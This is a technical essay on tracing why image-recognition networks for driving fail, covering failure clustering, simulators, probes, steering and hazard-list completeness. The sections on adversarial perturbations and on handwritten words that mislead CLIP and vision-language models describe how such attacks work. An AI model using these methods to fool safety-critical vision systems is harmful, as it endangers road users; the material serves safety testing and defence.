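A counterfactual test checks whether a network would still have failed if one thing in the image had been different. The tester takes an image x for which the network's output f(x; w) is wrong and makes a second image x′ that differs from it in a single property. If f(x′; w) is right, that property made the difference on that image. For the pedestrian in the floor-length coat, the tester would redraw her in trousers and leave the light, the pose and the street unchanged. If network A then detects her, the coat contributed to the original failure.

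It is hard to change one property alone. Dressing the pedestrian in trousers exposes the legs, but it also changes the pedestrian's outline and the amount of dark cloth in the picture. Different changes can fix the same failure. Network A might detect the woman in her long coat if the coat had two dark vertical stripes, which would suggest that the problem was the missing stripes, not the coat itself. But a tester would be unlikely to try stripes without some idea of what the network had learned.

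### Sorting failures by what the network relied on

Engineers usually inspect failure images for shared properties that might explain the failures, but they easily overlook a rare cause among thousands of images. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method that automates the sorting of failure images. The researchers tried it out with IEE, a Luxembourg supplier of in-car sensors.

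HUDD first calculates how much each of the network's internal units contributed to the wrong output. It starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 10, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. Repeating this down through the layers gives a heatmap H of relevance scores for every layer. The distance between failure images a and b is then

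d(a, b) = √( Σ (Hᵃᵢⱼ − Hᵇᵢⱼ)² ),

where the sum runs over all the entries of a layer's heatmap. Each image starts as a cluster of its own, and the program keeps merging the clusters that are most alike. It settles on the number of clusters beyond which further splitting would make them only slightly tighter, and uses the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

The team applied HUDD to six networks. The last column of the table assumes that an engineer looks at five images from each cluster.

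| Task | Failure images | Clusters | Share to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |

One of the gaze clusters contained eyes looking straight ahead. The engineers had defined eight directions, such as "top left", but no class for the centre, so the network could not output a correct answer. "Looking straight ahead" describes these images accurately, but the remedy is to add an output class, since changing the lighting or camera would not help.

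Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause counterfactually, as something whose removal reduces or removes the defect. Clustering alone can't establish such a cause, because it uses only images on which the network fails. If most drivers in a cluster wear glasses, the glasses may be the cause, or most drivers may also wear glasses in the images that the network gets right. Some clusters are also spurious, meaning that they mix images with no identifiable common cause.

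Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, checked clusters of failure images against causes they had planted. They took images that a network got right and altered them so that it failed. The nine alterations included a mask over the mouth, sunglasses, blur, darkness and an unfamiliar object on the back seat. These failures pass the counterfactual test, since the network was right until the team changed the image. The team then compared 99 ways of clustering the images. With the best methods, 94.3 per cent of the images in an average cluster shared a planted cause, and the clusters covered 96.7 per cent of the causes.

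The best method compared the images using a general-purpose network trained on ImageNet, and did not use the failing network's heatmaps. The planted causes may have favoured this approach, because almost any network can easily detect a white mask or a darkened picture. A cause that affects only the network under test might be harder to detect this way.

Attaoui and colleagues write that they can't accurately assess the clusters on failures that nobody deliberately introduced, because nobody knows all the causes. For three networks, they listed likely causes in terms of simulator settings, such as a head turned as far as it will go or a gaze close to the boundary between two labels. By their counts, 434 of the 5,371 gaze failures (8 per cent) matched none of these causes. The share was about 45 per cent both for open and closed eyes (223 of 506) and for head pose (715 of 1,580). The team suggests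 that some of these failures come from shadows that change the apparent shape of the nose, through a combination of light direction, light intensity and head position that no single setting controls. Even a match is weak evidence, because it means only that the image was near a setting the team expected to be difficult.

### From clusters to ranges of scene parameters

A simulator records every setting of a scene and lets the tester change it. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, used simulators to turn clusters of real photographs into written rules. Their method, SEDE, takes the clusters from HUDD and treats each in four steps:

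1. A genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the settings of its best images, looks for varied simulated images whose heatmaps place them in the cluster.
2. A second search looks close to these images for ones on which the network fails.
3. A third search looks for images that resemble the failing ones but on which the network succeeds.
4. A rule-learning program compares the two groups and expresses the difference as ranges of settings.

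For instance, a rule might be that the network fails when the driver's head is more than 60 degrees to one side and the angle of the light exceeds 45 degrees. The third step comes close to the counterfactual test, but a failing image and its successful neighbour may differ in several settings at once. SEDE also adds the range of any setting that doesn't help distinguish the two groups, because engineers may want to know what the failing images share. Some of the ranges in a rule may therefore be unrelated to the failure.

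The team tested two head-pose networks and one facial-landmark network. Their failures on real photographs formed 31 clusters, 27 of which the simulators could reproduce. For one of the 27, the second search found no failing image, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. That left 26 rules, and for each one the team generated 500 new images with random settings inside the rule's ranges. They then compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulated images.

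| Network | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy on images that fit a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more realistic simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower than on random images. Six of the 31 clusters had no rule shown to lower accuracy. So engineers can often name the conditions under which a particular network fails, at least after seeing its failures.

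None of the 26 rules describes a group of images on which a network always fails. Under the rule with the most failures, the landmark network still got 10 of the 500 images right, and under the rule with the fewest, a head-pose network got about 400 right. The ranges raise the failure rate, often by a lot, but they don't meet the formal condition that all images with the same description must give the same result. Tighter ranges or more settings might come closer. The simpler simulator has only 13 settings and the other has 23, far fewer than the properties of a real face in a real car.

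Fahmy and colleagues then retrained the networks with 50 simulated images per rule. For the head-pose network with the more realistic simulator, accuracy on real photographs rose from 51.0 to 69.7 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent after retraining with the same number of random simulated images. The absolute gains are probably too high, because the head-pose test photographs all show one person and the team chose the best of three retrained networks by their accuracy on the test photographs. The comparison with random images is fairer, because the team chose those networks in the same way. It suggests that the rules had identified relevant conditions. But the retrained networks correctly handled many of the same photographs that the original networks had got wrong, so those failures depended on the networks' weights as well as on the images.

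### Separating a suspect from its circumstances

Testers often already suspect a cause of failure because a network does badly on some group of images. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, looked for a way to check, with little computation, whether the property that defines such a group causes the poor performance. They trained a network to label the pixels of 7,394 street scenes from the CARLA simulator and scored it on 24,424 pedestrians. The simulator chooses its pedestrians from a set of digital figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23.

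They did not redraw any pictures. Instead, they paired each pedestrian of a suspect figure with the most similar pedestrian of one of the four best figures, judged by distance from the car, share of the body in view, size in the picture and horizontal position. (When the other figure had fewer examples, they matched in the opposite direction.) If P is the overlap between the predicted and the correct pixels, the matched gap is

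Δ = average of P(xᵢ) − P(yᵢ),

taken over all pairs that are similar enough, with x from the better figure and y from the suspect.

Before matching, figure 9 trailed the four best figures by 0.16 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. After matching, the gap lay between −0.03 and 0.05, so the figure itself probably did not cause the low scores. Its pedestrians appeared in more difficult circumstances. Among the pedestrians of three better figures, those who matched figure 9's pedestrians scored 0.38 to 0.43, while the rest scored 0.60 to 0.62. For figure 23, the gap grew from 0.18–0.20 to 0.22–0.24 after matching, so its appearance probably did lower its scores.

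One of the two suspected attributes therefore proved to be a likely cause. Two cases are too few for a general rate, but they show that an engineer could easily collect new images of the wrong figure. The study also excludes pedestrians the network missed completely, which are the most dangerous failures, and it scores the network on its own training images. Matching controls only for recorded properties. As Gannamaneni and colleagues note, figure 23 had about half as many training examples as the best figure, so its appearance may be a problem only because the network saw too few examples of it.

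When nobody can restage a scene, engineers can still estimate what a change would do from ordinary driving records, provided they know which conditions influence which. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, propose to draw these influences as arrows between conditions and to attach a table of probabilities to each condition. In their first example, weather affects both the brightness of an object and the chance that the detector misses it, and brightness affects that chance too. To find the effect of setting the brightness to b, one averages over the usual mixture of weather v:

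P(miss | do(b)) = Σ P(miss | b, v) · P(v).

The probabilities are illustrative and don't come from a real perception system. They give these miss rates:

| Brightness | Scenes that happen to have it | Scenes set to it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High brightness itself slightly harms detection. The detector seems to do best on bright objects only because bright scenes are mostly sunny. An engineer who relied on the middle column and brightened the camera's dark pictures would raise the overall miss rate from 5.50 to 5.66 per cent, whereas shifting pictures towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 per cent. Comparing average scores on images with and without a marked hazard can mislead in the same way.

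In a second illustrative example, with two sensors, heavy traffic multiplies the system's miss rate by 9.6 compared with light traffic. Gansch and colleagues remove the boxes that the older kind of diagram has for each sensor's insufficiencies and include their effect in the probability tables instead. The factor of 9.6 therefore reflects both the traffic and the particular pair of perception algorithms, and engineers who retrain either algorithm have to estimate it again.

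An earlier version of the approach used real recordings, though from laser scanners instead of cameras. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) estimated the tables from about 20,000 instances, mostly from highways near Stuttgart. Experts drew the arrows between conditions such as weather, reflection and occlusion. If the experts leave out a common cause, the calculation can attribute its effect to the wrong condition, and more recordings won't correct the mistake.

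### Changes that people tolerate

A network may fail on an altered picture because the alteration destroyed information, or because the network doesn't use information that is still there. Hu and colleagues used people to tell these cases apart for their eight alterations, all of which match entries in CV-HAZOP. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged every picture, and each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures.

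The team measured the strength of an alteration by the visible change,

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where VIF is a standard estimate of how much visual information survives from the original x in the altered picture x′. If people can't notice the change, or if it improves the picture, Δᵥ is 0. For each alteration, the team looked for the value of Δᵥ at which human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. In photographs of ordinary size, people tolerated defocus blur up to 0.98 but shifts in colour only up to 0.48.

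Pictures below this limit generally still contain what the task requires, so Hu and colleagues require a network to be right at least as often on altered pictures as on the originals, within the limit for accuracy. Within a similar limit for consistency, the network must also keep its original answer as often as it does when the change is minimal. This second requirement can be checked without correct labels, but a network can meet it by making the same mistake before and after the alteration.

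None of the 13 networks satisfied the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but a network can fail this test either because it is worse than required or because the estimate was too uncertain to show that it met them. ResNet50 was right on 99.53 per cent of the original photographs and 99.08 per cent of those with added noise, a gap of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the gap plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less, so even a network with no gap would fail unless the estimate had no uncertainty.

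The differences between networks are more informative. On the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, contrast changes within the human limit lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for the best network and 8.0 for the worst. Both networks were tested on the same range of changes, which people could handle. Lost information therefore can't explain the tenfold difference, which must come from how well each network used the information that remained.

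The human limit is an average for a given strength of alteration. A few pictures altered less than the limit may be unreadable, and people might read many of those altered more if they could look for longer than a fifth of a second. To tell whether a single failure occurred because the alteration removed the information or because the model didn't use it, a tester has to show people that picture and give them time to study it.

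### Changes too small to notice

People tolerate some changes because they can't see them at all. An adversarial perturbation alters many pixels, each by too little for a person to notice, and flips the network's output. To compute one, an attacker uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on the network's loss. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but there the pixels stay fixed and the weights move. In the simplest method, the altered image is

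x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; w), y)),

where L is the loss, y the correct answer and ε the size of the step, for example one grey level. Every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever makes the correct answer less likely.

An invented example shows why the direction of the changes matters. A 640-by-480 image has 307,200 pixels. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single grey level shifts the network's score for "person" by 0.00001, and that these effects add up, as they roughly do when changes are tiny. If every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 3.1. If each pixel moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.006. If the network loses a pedestrian only when the score falls by at least 2, only the first set of changes would make it miss her.

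A camera engineer would describe both pictures as having faint noise with a strength of one grey level. Both would fall under the same catalogue entry for noise, or under none. Yet the changed pixels caused the failure, because restoring them brings back the right answer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) makes the related point that such changes fit the definition of a counterfactual but are often meaningless as explanations.

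Engineers could list all 307,200 changes without mentioning the network, but the list would describe only one picture and wouldn't help them recognise the next harmful one. The general rule for finding harmful changes is the formula above, which includes the weights w. So the cause is in the image, but engineers can't specify it as a kind of image content without referring to the weights.

A perturbation computed on one network often fools others as well, which seems to favour an image cause. Such transfer depends on how many pixels have the same harmful direction in both networks. In the example, suppose that a second network is equally sensitive to every pixel but shares the harmful direction in only 60 per cent of them. The perturbation then lowers the second network's score by 20 per cent of 3.1, or about 0.6. That is roughly a hundred times the effect of random noise, but too little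 to make the network miss the pedestrian. If the direction were the same in 85 per cent of the pixels, the score would fall by about 2.2 and the second network would miss her too.

Transfer thus depends on how similar the networks' gradients are. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, including faint patterns that help with the task but that people don't notice, and a perturbation that disturbs such a pattern can affect all of them. Sharing a weakness doesn't make it a physical hazard, however. Ten networks may all miss the long coat because they learned from the same dataset. Networks with the same training data can also differ in how vulnerable they are, as Le and Cao's ten digit-reading networks showed. Le and Cao did not test whether a change that fools one of the ten also fools another, so their result concerns the fragility of each network and not directly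 transfer.

Ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to line up with a network's gradient across hundreds of thousands of pixels, so testers concerned with weather and dirty lenses can reasonably leave adversarial perturbations to their colleagues in security. But testers can't cover these perturbations by adding a row to the catalogue, because they would need the network before they could make an example, and would have to compute a new one each time the network was retrained.

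## Measurements inside the network

Engineers who have a network's weights can record its internal activations as it processes an image. These recordings can show whether a network that failed had extracted the information it needed. Engineers can also change one internal component and see whether the failure disappears.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a network turns the image into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact about the scene from this list, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Engineers run labelled images through the network without changing its weights and store the activations h of one layer. They then train the probe

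p = σ(v · h + b),

where p is the estimated probability of a pedestrian, v contains one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only v and b. The engineers then measure the probe's accuracy on images they kept out of its training.

This probe is linear, meaning that it only adds up weighted activations. A more powerful probe might solve the task by itself, as *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) points out, and its success would then reveal little about the network. However, a linear probe can miss information that later layers can convert into a readable form. This is less of a problem at the last layer, where the difference between the scores of two candidate words is itself a weighted sum of the activations. A linear probe there can in principle read anything that could decide the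 choice between them.

High probe accuracy shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it. A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to distinguish ordinary photographs from copies with an added word. It separated the two sets perfectly, even though many of the ordinary photographs contained writing, such as watermarks. The classifier labeled these photographs as free of text because it had learned what the added words looked like, rather than how to detect text in general.

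### Readable information and wrong answers

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to investigate why small models fail on simple questions about traffic. A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images. Its vision encoder processes the image, and a projector converts the result into a form suitable for a language model, which combines it with the question. The team tested five models with fewer than four billion weights, since the computers in cars can't run much larger ones. For one of the five, VST, they tested two versions with different training.

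The team used the CARLA simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one thing:

- whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present
- how many there were, from none to four
- which of a truck's blinkers was on, or which side of the road a pedestrian was on
- whether a pedestrian or a bicycle was heading left or right

The objects were between 5 and 50 metres away. For each distance, the team typically trained a probe on 400 images per answer and tested it on 50 from a different simulated town. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two of the questions at 5 metres, where guessing would give 50. The probes read the last layer.

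| Model | Blinker: answers | Blinker: probe | Walking direction: answers | Walking direction: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100.0 | 99.9 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| VST, first version | 58.0 | 98.1 | 50.0 | 62.6 |
| VST, further training | 81.0 | 99.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50.0 | 89.2 | 50.0 | 66.6 |

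InternVL3.5 does no better than guessing on the blinkers, although a probe can read the right answer from its last layer almost every time. The team calls this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which a linear probe can't read the information from the last layer either. Walking direction comes close to a perceptual failure, since the probes do only slightly better than chance on it.

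Cognitive failures are hard to attribute to physical hazards. In the CV-HAZOP model, a hazard causes information to be lost between the scene and the answer, but in these failures the information was still present at the last layer. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL also answered correctly on the same images.

Perceptual failures may come from information lost inside the network as well as from the image. In the middle layers of the vision encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, probes could decode the pedestrian's direction to some extent, provided the team kept the activations from the left and right of the image separate. Probes did worse at later layers, so at least part of the loss occurred after the pixels had reached the network.

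Distance is a better candidate for a physical cause. At 30 metres, a pedestrian takes up only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920-by-1,080 image, and the probes became less accurate with distance for every kind of question. But for pedestrians at 50 metres, the probes' accuracy on Ovis2.5, corrected for guessing, rose by 32 per cent between the first and last layers of the language model, so the encoder must have passed on some information that the probes at the earlier layers didn't detect.

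The wording of the question also affected the results. The prompts behind the table listed the possible answers. When the team left out this list and compared the model's probabilities for "left" and "right", accuracy on the blinkers fell from 100 per cent to 50 per cent for Ovis2.5 and 52 per cent for Qwen3-VL. The images and weights were unchanged. When a model also takes a question as input, even a complete description of the image and the weights can't predict every failure.

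One possible reason for cognitive failures is that a model divides its probability among several versions of the right answer, such as "Two" and "tw", so a wrong word ends up more probable than any one of them. The team found signs of this in some cases but could not explain others.

To check that the probes had not just learned the look of the simulator, the team tested some of them on real photographs from nuScenes, a collection of street scenes. The probes detected whether a pedestrian was present in 82 to 98 per cent of 168 photographs, depending on the model, and counted pedestrians correctly in 62 to 90 per cent of 52 photographs. The team did not test blinkers or walking direction on real photographs, so the clearest example of a cognitive failure comes only from simulated images.

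### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

The blinker probe may have found a trace that plays no part in the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that a probe relied on with those that most affected a model's true-or-false answers, and found little overlap. Removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. How engineers fit the probe also matters. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted with a penalty on large weights came close to the directions that worked best when researchers intervened in the network.

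Theodoridis and colleagues therefore intervened as well. They took the probe's weights, rescaled them into a vector s of length 1, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was describing an image:

h′ = h + αs.

If the model uses this direction, a push from "left blinker" towards "right blinker" should make the same change in the description. The team counted a success only if the rest of the description stayed accurate. They succeeded in at least 94 per cent of the usable cases with every model for the presence of a pedestrian, and in 26 of 31 with InternVL3.5 for the blinkers. The direction can therefore influence what InternVL3.5 writes, even though the model answers the direct question no better than chance. The test was generous because the team tried five values of α per image and only one had to work.

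The objection seems to hold for DriveFusionQA. A probe could read the number of pedestrians from its last layer 82 per cent of the time, but steering changed the number in only 3 of 38 descriptions. The team did not search thoroughly for the best place to intervene, so steering at another layer might have had more effect.

To study why models raise false alarms on building sites, Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, pasted the same worker close to an excavator and far from it in 355 scenes and asked two vision-language models whether the worker was in danger. Probes distinguished near from far scenes fairly well in both models. The models gave the near version a higher danger score in 79 and 73 per cent of the pairs, respectively, but still called 74 and 100 per cent of the far scenes hazardous.

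Zhou explains this by splitting the score S into parts:

S = b + Δr + ε,

where r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, b is the average score of the far scenes, Δ is the effect of moving the worker close, and ε is whatever remains. The model reports a hazard if S is above zero. Suppose that b is 2 and Δ is 1. A near worker then scores about 3 and a far one about 2, so the model ranks the scenes correctly and raises the alarm for both.

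The high b arose largely because the models had learned to associate danger with the presence of both a worker and an excavator. In one model, adding a worker anywhere in the scene affected the score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker close, and in the other, 3.2 times as much. This association does not depend on glare or blur, and sharper images would not lower b. Zhou could not trace the association to particular components. Changing individual neurons or attention heads (components that gather information from selected parts of the input) did not remove the bias, and neither did steering. Making the decision depend on the model's own internal reading of the distance did help. In one model, this raised the share of far scenes correctly judged safe by 22 percentage points without missing more of the near ones.

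### Written words that override the object

Researchers have had more success locating the cause when a written word makes a model misidentify an object. CLIP-type models classify an image by choosing the text label that matches it best. Because they are trained on pictures paired with text, they can recognise written words as well as objects. If somebody writes "taxi" on a note and sticks it next to a clock, the model may label the picture "taxi".

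For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten notes, then made a copy of each with the word covered in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object and the word. The table shows how often five of the models chose the object.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP from OpenAI (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
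| LLaVA with Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Covering the word restores the right answer in most cases, so the word counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. Accuracy also fell as the notes took up more of the picture. The same notes misled OpenAI's CLIP about two-thirds of the time, but misled GPT-4o, a model from 2024, only about 3 per cent of the time. LLaVA uses that CLIP model as its vision encoder and seems to have inherited the weakness.

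Training data alone can produce large differences. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same architecture but different training sets, and their accuracy with the word visible ranged from 68.4 to 91.8 per cent. A model trained on a large collection called CommonPool scored 88.7 per cent, while one trained on a subset of it scored only 71.2. The subset's creators had used an OpenAI CLIP model to keep pictures that matched their captions well. Such a filter may favour pictures with the caption printed on them, which would teach a model trained on the subset to rely on writing. However, the filtering also changed the amount of training data, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

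Hufe and colleagues looked for where in CLIP a word added to an image overrides the object shown. At each layer, they trained one probe to name the object and another to name the word. Accuracy rose gradually across the layers for the object, but jumped in the second half of the network for the word. They then measured how much of each attention head's attention went to the part of the image with text, and found a few heads that concentrated on it.

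To test whether these heads caused the errors, the team stopped them from writing to the network's running summary of the image. They switched off heads one after another, starting with those that attended most to text, and skipped any that didn't help. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. This affected at most about a tenth of the heads in any model. For one of the five models, ViT-L, the accuracies were:

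| | No added word | Added word |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 79.8% | 51.9% |
| Word-reading heads off | 79.5% | 72.2% |

Adding the word lowers the intact network's score by about 28 points and the altered network's by about 7, so these heads account for roughly three-quarters of the drop. The images in the right-hand column are identical in both rows. An engineer can prevent most of these errors by removing the word from the picture or by switching off the heads.

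Like other learned features, the heads do no harm until an image activates them, and switching them off makes almost no difference in the left-hand column. But the word also does much less harm to a network without these heads. Testers can reasonably list "misleading writing" as a visual hazard and photograph it, but how dangerous it is depends on whether the network has learned to recognize text and how heavily it relies on that text.

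Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found word-reading heads by looking for those that respond to groups of pictures with little in common except writing. Suppressing these heads raised accuracy, averaged over five CLIP models, from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent on one set of photographs with misleading words, and lowered it by one point on ordinary pictures. Hufe and colleagues used a different method but arrived at similar heads and similar repairs, so their finding is less likely to be a quirk of their own test images.

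### From neurons to training images

Words are a convenient case because researchers knew what to look for. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, present a method for finding learned features that nobody expected. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly, crops them to the relevant part, and passes them through a CLIP-type model F. The average result,

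ϑ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ),

describes what the n image crops have in common. Since CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, engineers can search all the neurons for a phrase such as "palm tree". A separate score estimates how much each neuron contributes to a given output.

In a ResNet50 classifier, the method showed that the label "ox" depended partly on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The images that activated these neurons most strongly indicated that the dependence came from training pictures of farmers working with oxen. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures with these things but no ox. One of them alone rarely misled the network, but when a picture combined all three, "ox" was among the network's top five labels more than half the time. Such a picture can be sharp and well lit, and a hazard analyst would have no reason to list palm trees among the things that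 make oxen hard to recognise.

The team also examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They found neurons that responded to rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin, all of which influenced the diagnosis. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer to correct this hardly helped. Accuracy still dropped by more than 20 per cent when the team added a red tint to pictures of non-melanoma conditions. The network evidently carried the same information in neurons that the team had not labelled.

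Changing the training data worked much better. Dreyer and colleagues used the labelled neurons to find and remove training pictures with rulers, plasters or red skin. They then retrained the network while pasting such artefacts onto the remaining pictures at random, so that a ruler was no longer associated with the diagnosis. This greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to all three. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of removing pictures and pasting in artefacts, but both changed the training data, and the test pictures stayed the same.

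## What this means for the completeness of hazard lists

Nobody would have listed palm trees as a hazard for recognising oxen before Dreyer and colleagues examined the classifier's neurons. Engineers can add such an entry afterwards, but at some point they have to decide whether their list is complete enough to rely on. "Complete" can mean at least four things here:

- Complete procedure: the experts considered every combination of guide word and parameter.
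- Complete list: every known physical condition that makes images hard to interpret has an entry.
- Complete testing: testers have tried the network on every condition in the list.
- Complete failure coverage: every failure of this particular network falls under an entry.

### What a catalogue can reach

Zendel and colleagues can call the CV-HAZOP procedure complete because they worked through all 884 combinations of parameter and guide word, which an outsider could check by looking for empty cells in the worksheets. But it is complete only for the parameters and guide words they chose, and one more guide word would have added 52 combinations. According to *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), there is no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field, so the choice depends on the expertise of whoever starts the analysis. Ten of CV-HAZOP's 17 guide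 words are adaptations or additions of this kind.

A complete list is harder to establish, because the list itself doesn't show which conditions are missing. Experts who search separately can at least estimate how many hazards they have overlooked. Suppose one analyst finds 40 hazards at a location, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second analyst found 60 per cent of the first one's hazards (24 of 40). If the two searched independently, the second analyst's 30 hazards are probably about 60 per cent of all the hazards there, so the total is about 50. Together they listed 46, so about four are missing.

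At least three analysts covered each location in CV-HAZOP, so the group could have made such an estimate, but the 2015 paper doesn't report how much their findings overlapped. The estimate would probably be too optimistic anyway, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It would also leave out hazards that no expert could think of, such as a network's reliance on trouser legs.

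Even a complete hazard list becomes outdated. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and which many datasets lack. A network trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

Complete testing is achievable if the testers first decide how many images each condition needs and how severe the condition must be. Zendel and colleagues compared three stereo datasets with their hazard list and found that all three lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources together. They later compared five datasets and published a list of the test cases still missing, so other researchers can see what to record next.

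In the head-pose test by Attaoui and colleagues, about 45 per cent of the failures matched none of the causes the team had listed. A list can easily cover every failure if it includes an entry as broad as "unusual object", but a useful entry would help engineers tell the images on which the network fails from those on which it succeeds.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, need something close to this kind of completeness. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires developers to understand all the ways a machine-learning component can contribute to a hazardous event, and suggests a HAZOP or a similar process for this. Developers may also use a checklist of typical requirements, but experts must then review whether it is sufficient.

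| Meaning | Can engineers reach it? | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure | Yes, for the chosen parameters and guide words | Still holds |
| Complete list | Only as far as current knowledge goes, and without proof | Still holds, unless the world has changed |
| Complete testing | Yes, for a fixed number of images per condition | Testers can keep the images but must repeat the tests |
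| Complete failure coverage | Trivially with broad entries, otherwise only as an estimate | Engineers need a new estimate |

### Combinations of hazards

Hazards also occur together. A network may work in fog and in glare but fail when a low sun shines through fog. The 947 entries of the 2015 catalogue form 447,931 pairs of hazards, and the 1,470 rows of the full list form 1,079,715. Many of these pairs are impossible, such as no light source together with too many light sources. But even the 289 entries relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs, while KITTI, the largest of the three stereo datasets, had 194 image pairs.

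WildDash has a much shorter list of ten hazard clusters, each with three grades. This still allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of grades. The 141 positive test images from 2018 can cover at most 141 of them, or 0.24 per cent.

Testers of ordinary software often test every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Ten hazards form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of grades, which makes 405 cases. Each image covers 45 of them, one for each pair. A standard statistical design covers all 405 with 27 images if the testers can choose the grades freely. They can in a simulator but hardly on the road, where severe grades of some hazards are rare. Covering every pair would therefore be a reasonable goal for complete testing, and it would catch the failure in sunlit fog.

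Even a test of all 59,049 profiles would not show that every kind of failure had been found. Suppose a simulator produces one image for each profile, and Network A finds every pedestrian except those in floor-length coats, who appear in one image in 10,000 whatever the light and weather. The test would then produce about six failures, under profiles that may have nothing in common. Analysts would probably treat them as isolated errors or blame whatever hazards were present. They would also judge the other 59,043 or so profiles safe, although the network would miss long coats under those too. If the coats appeared in only one image in 100,000, the test would have a 55 per cent chance of finding no failures.

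### What random tests add

Willers and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP for testing for problems that engineers know or can predict. For unknown problems, they recommend test data collected at random on the road, because engineers can find these problems only "by chance".

Random tests also put a limit on failures that nobody has listed. Suppose a network fails on a share p of the scenes it will meet, and testers draw n scenes independently from the same mixture. The chance that they see no failure is

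(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate p is 3/n and n is large, the chance of seeing no failures in n scenes, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so testers who see no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 scenes without a failure, for example, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

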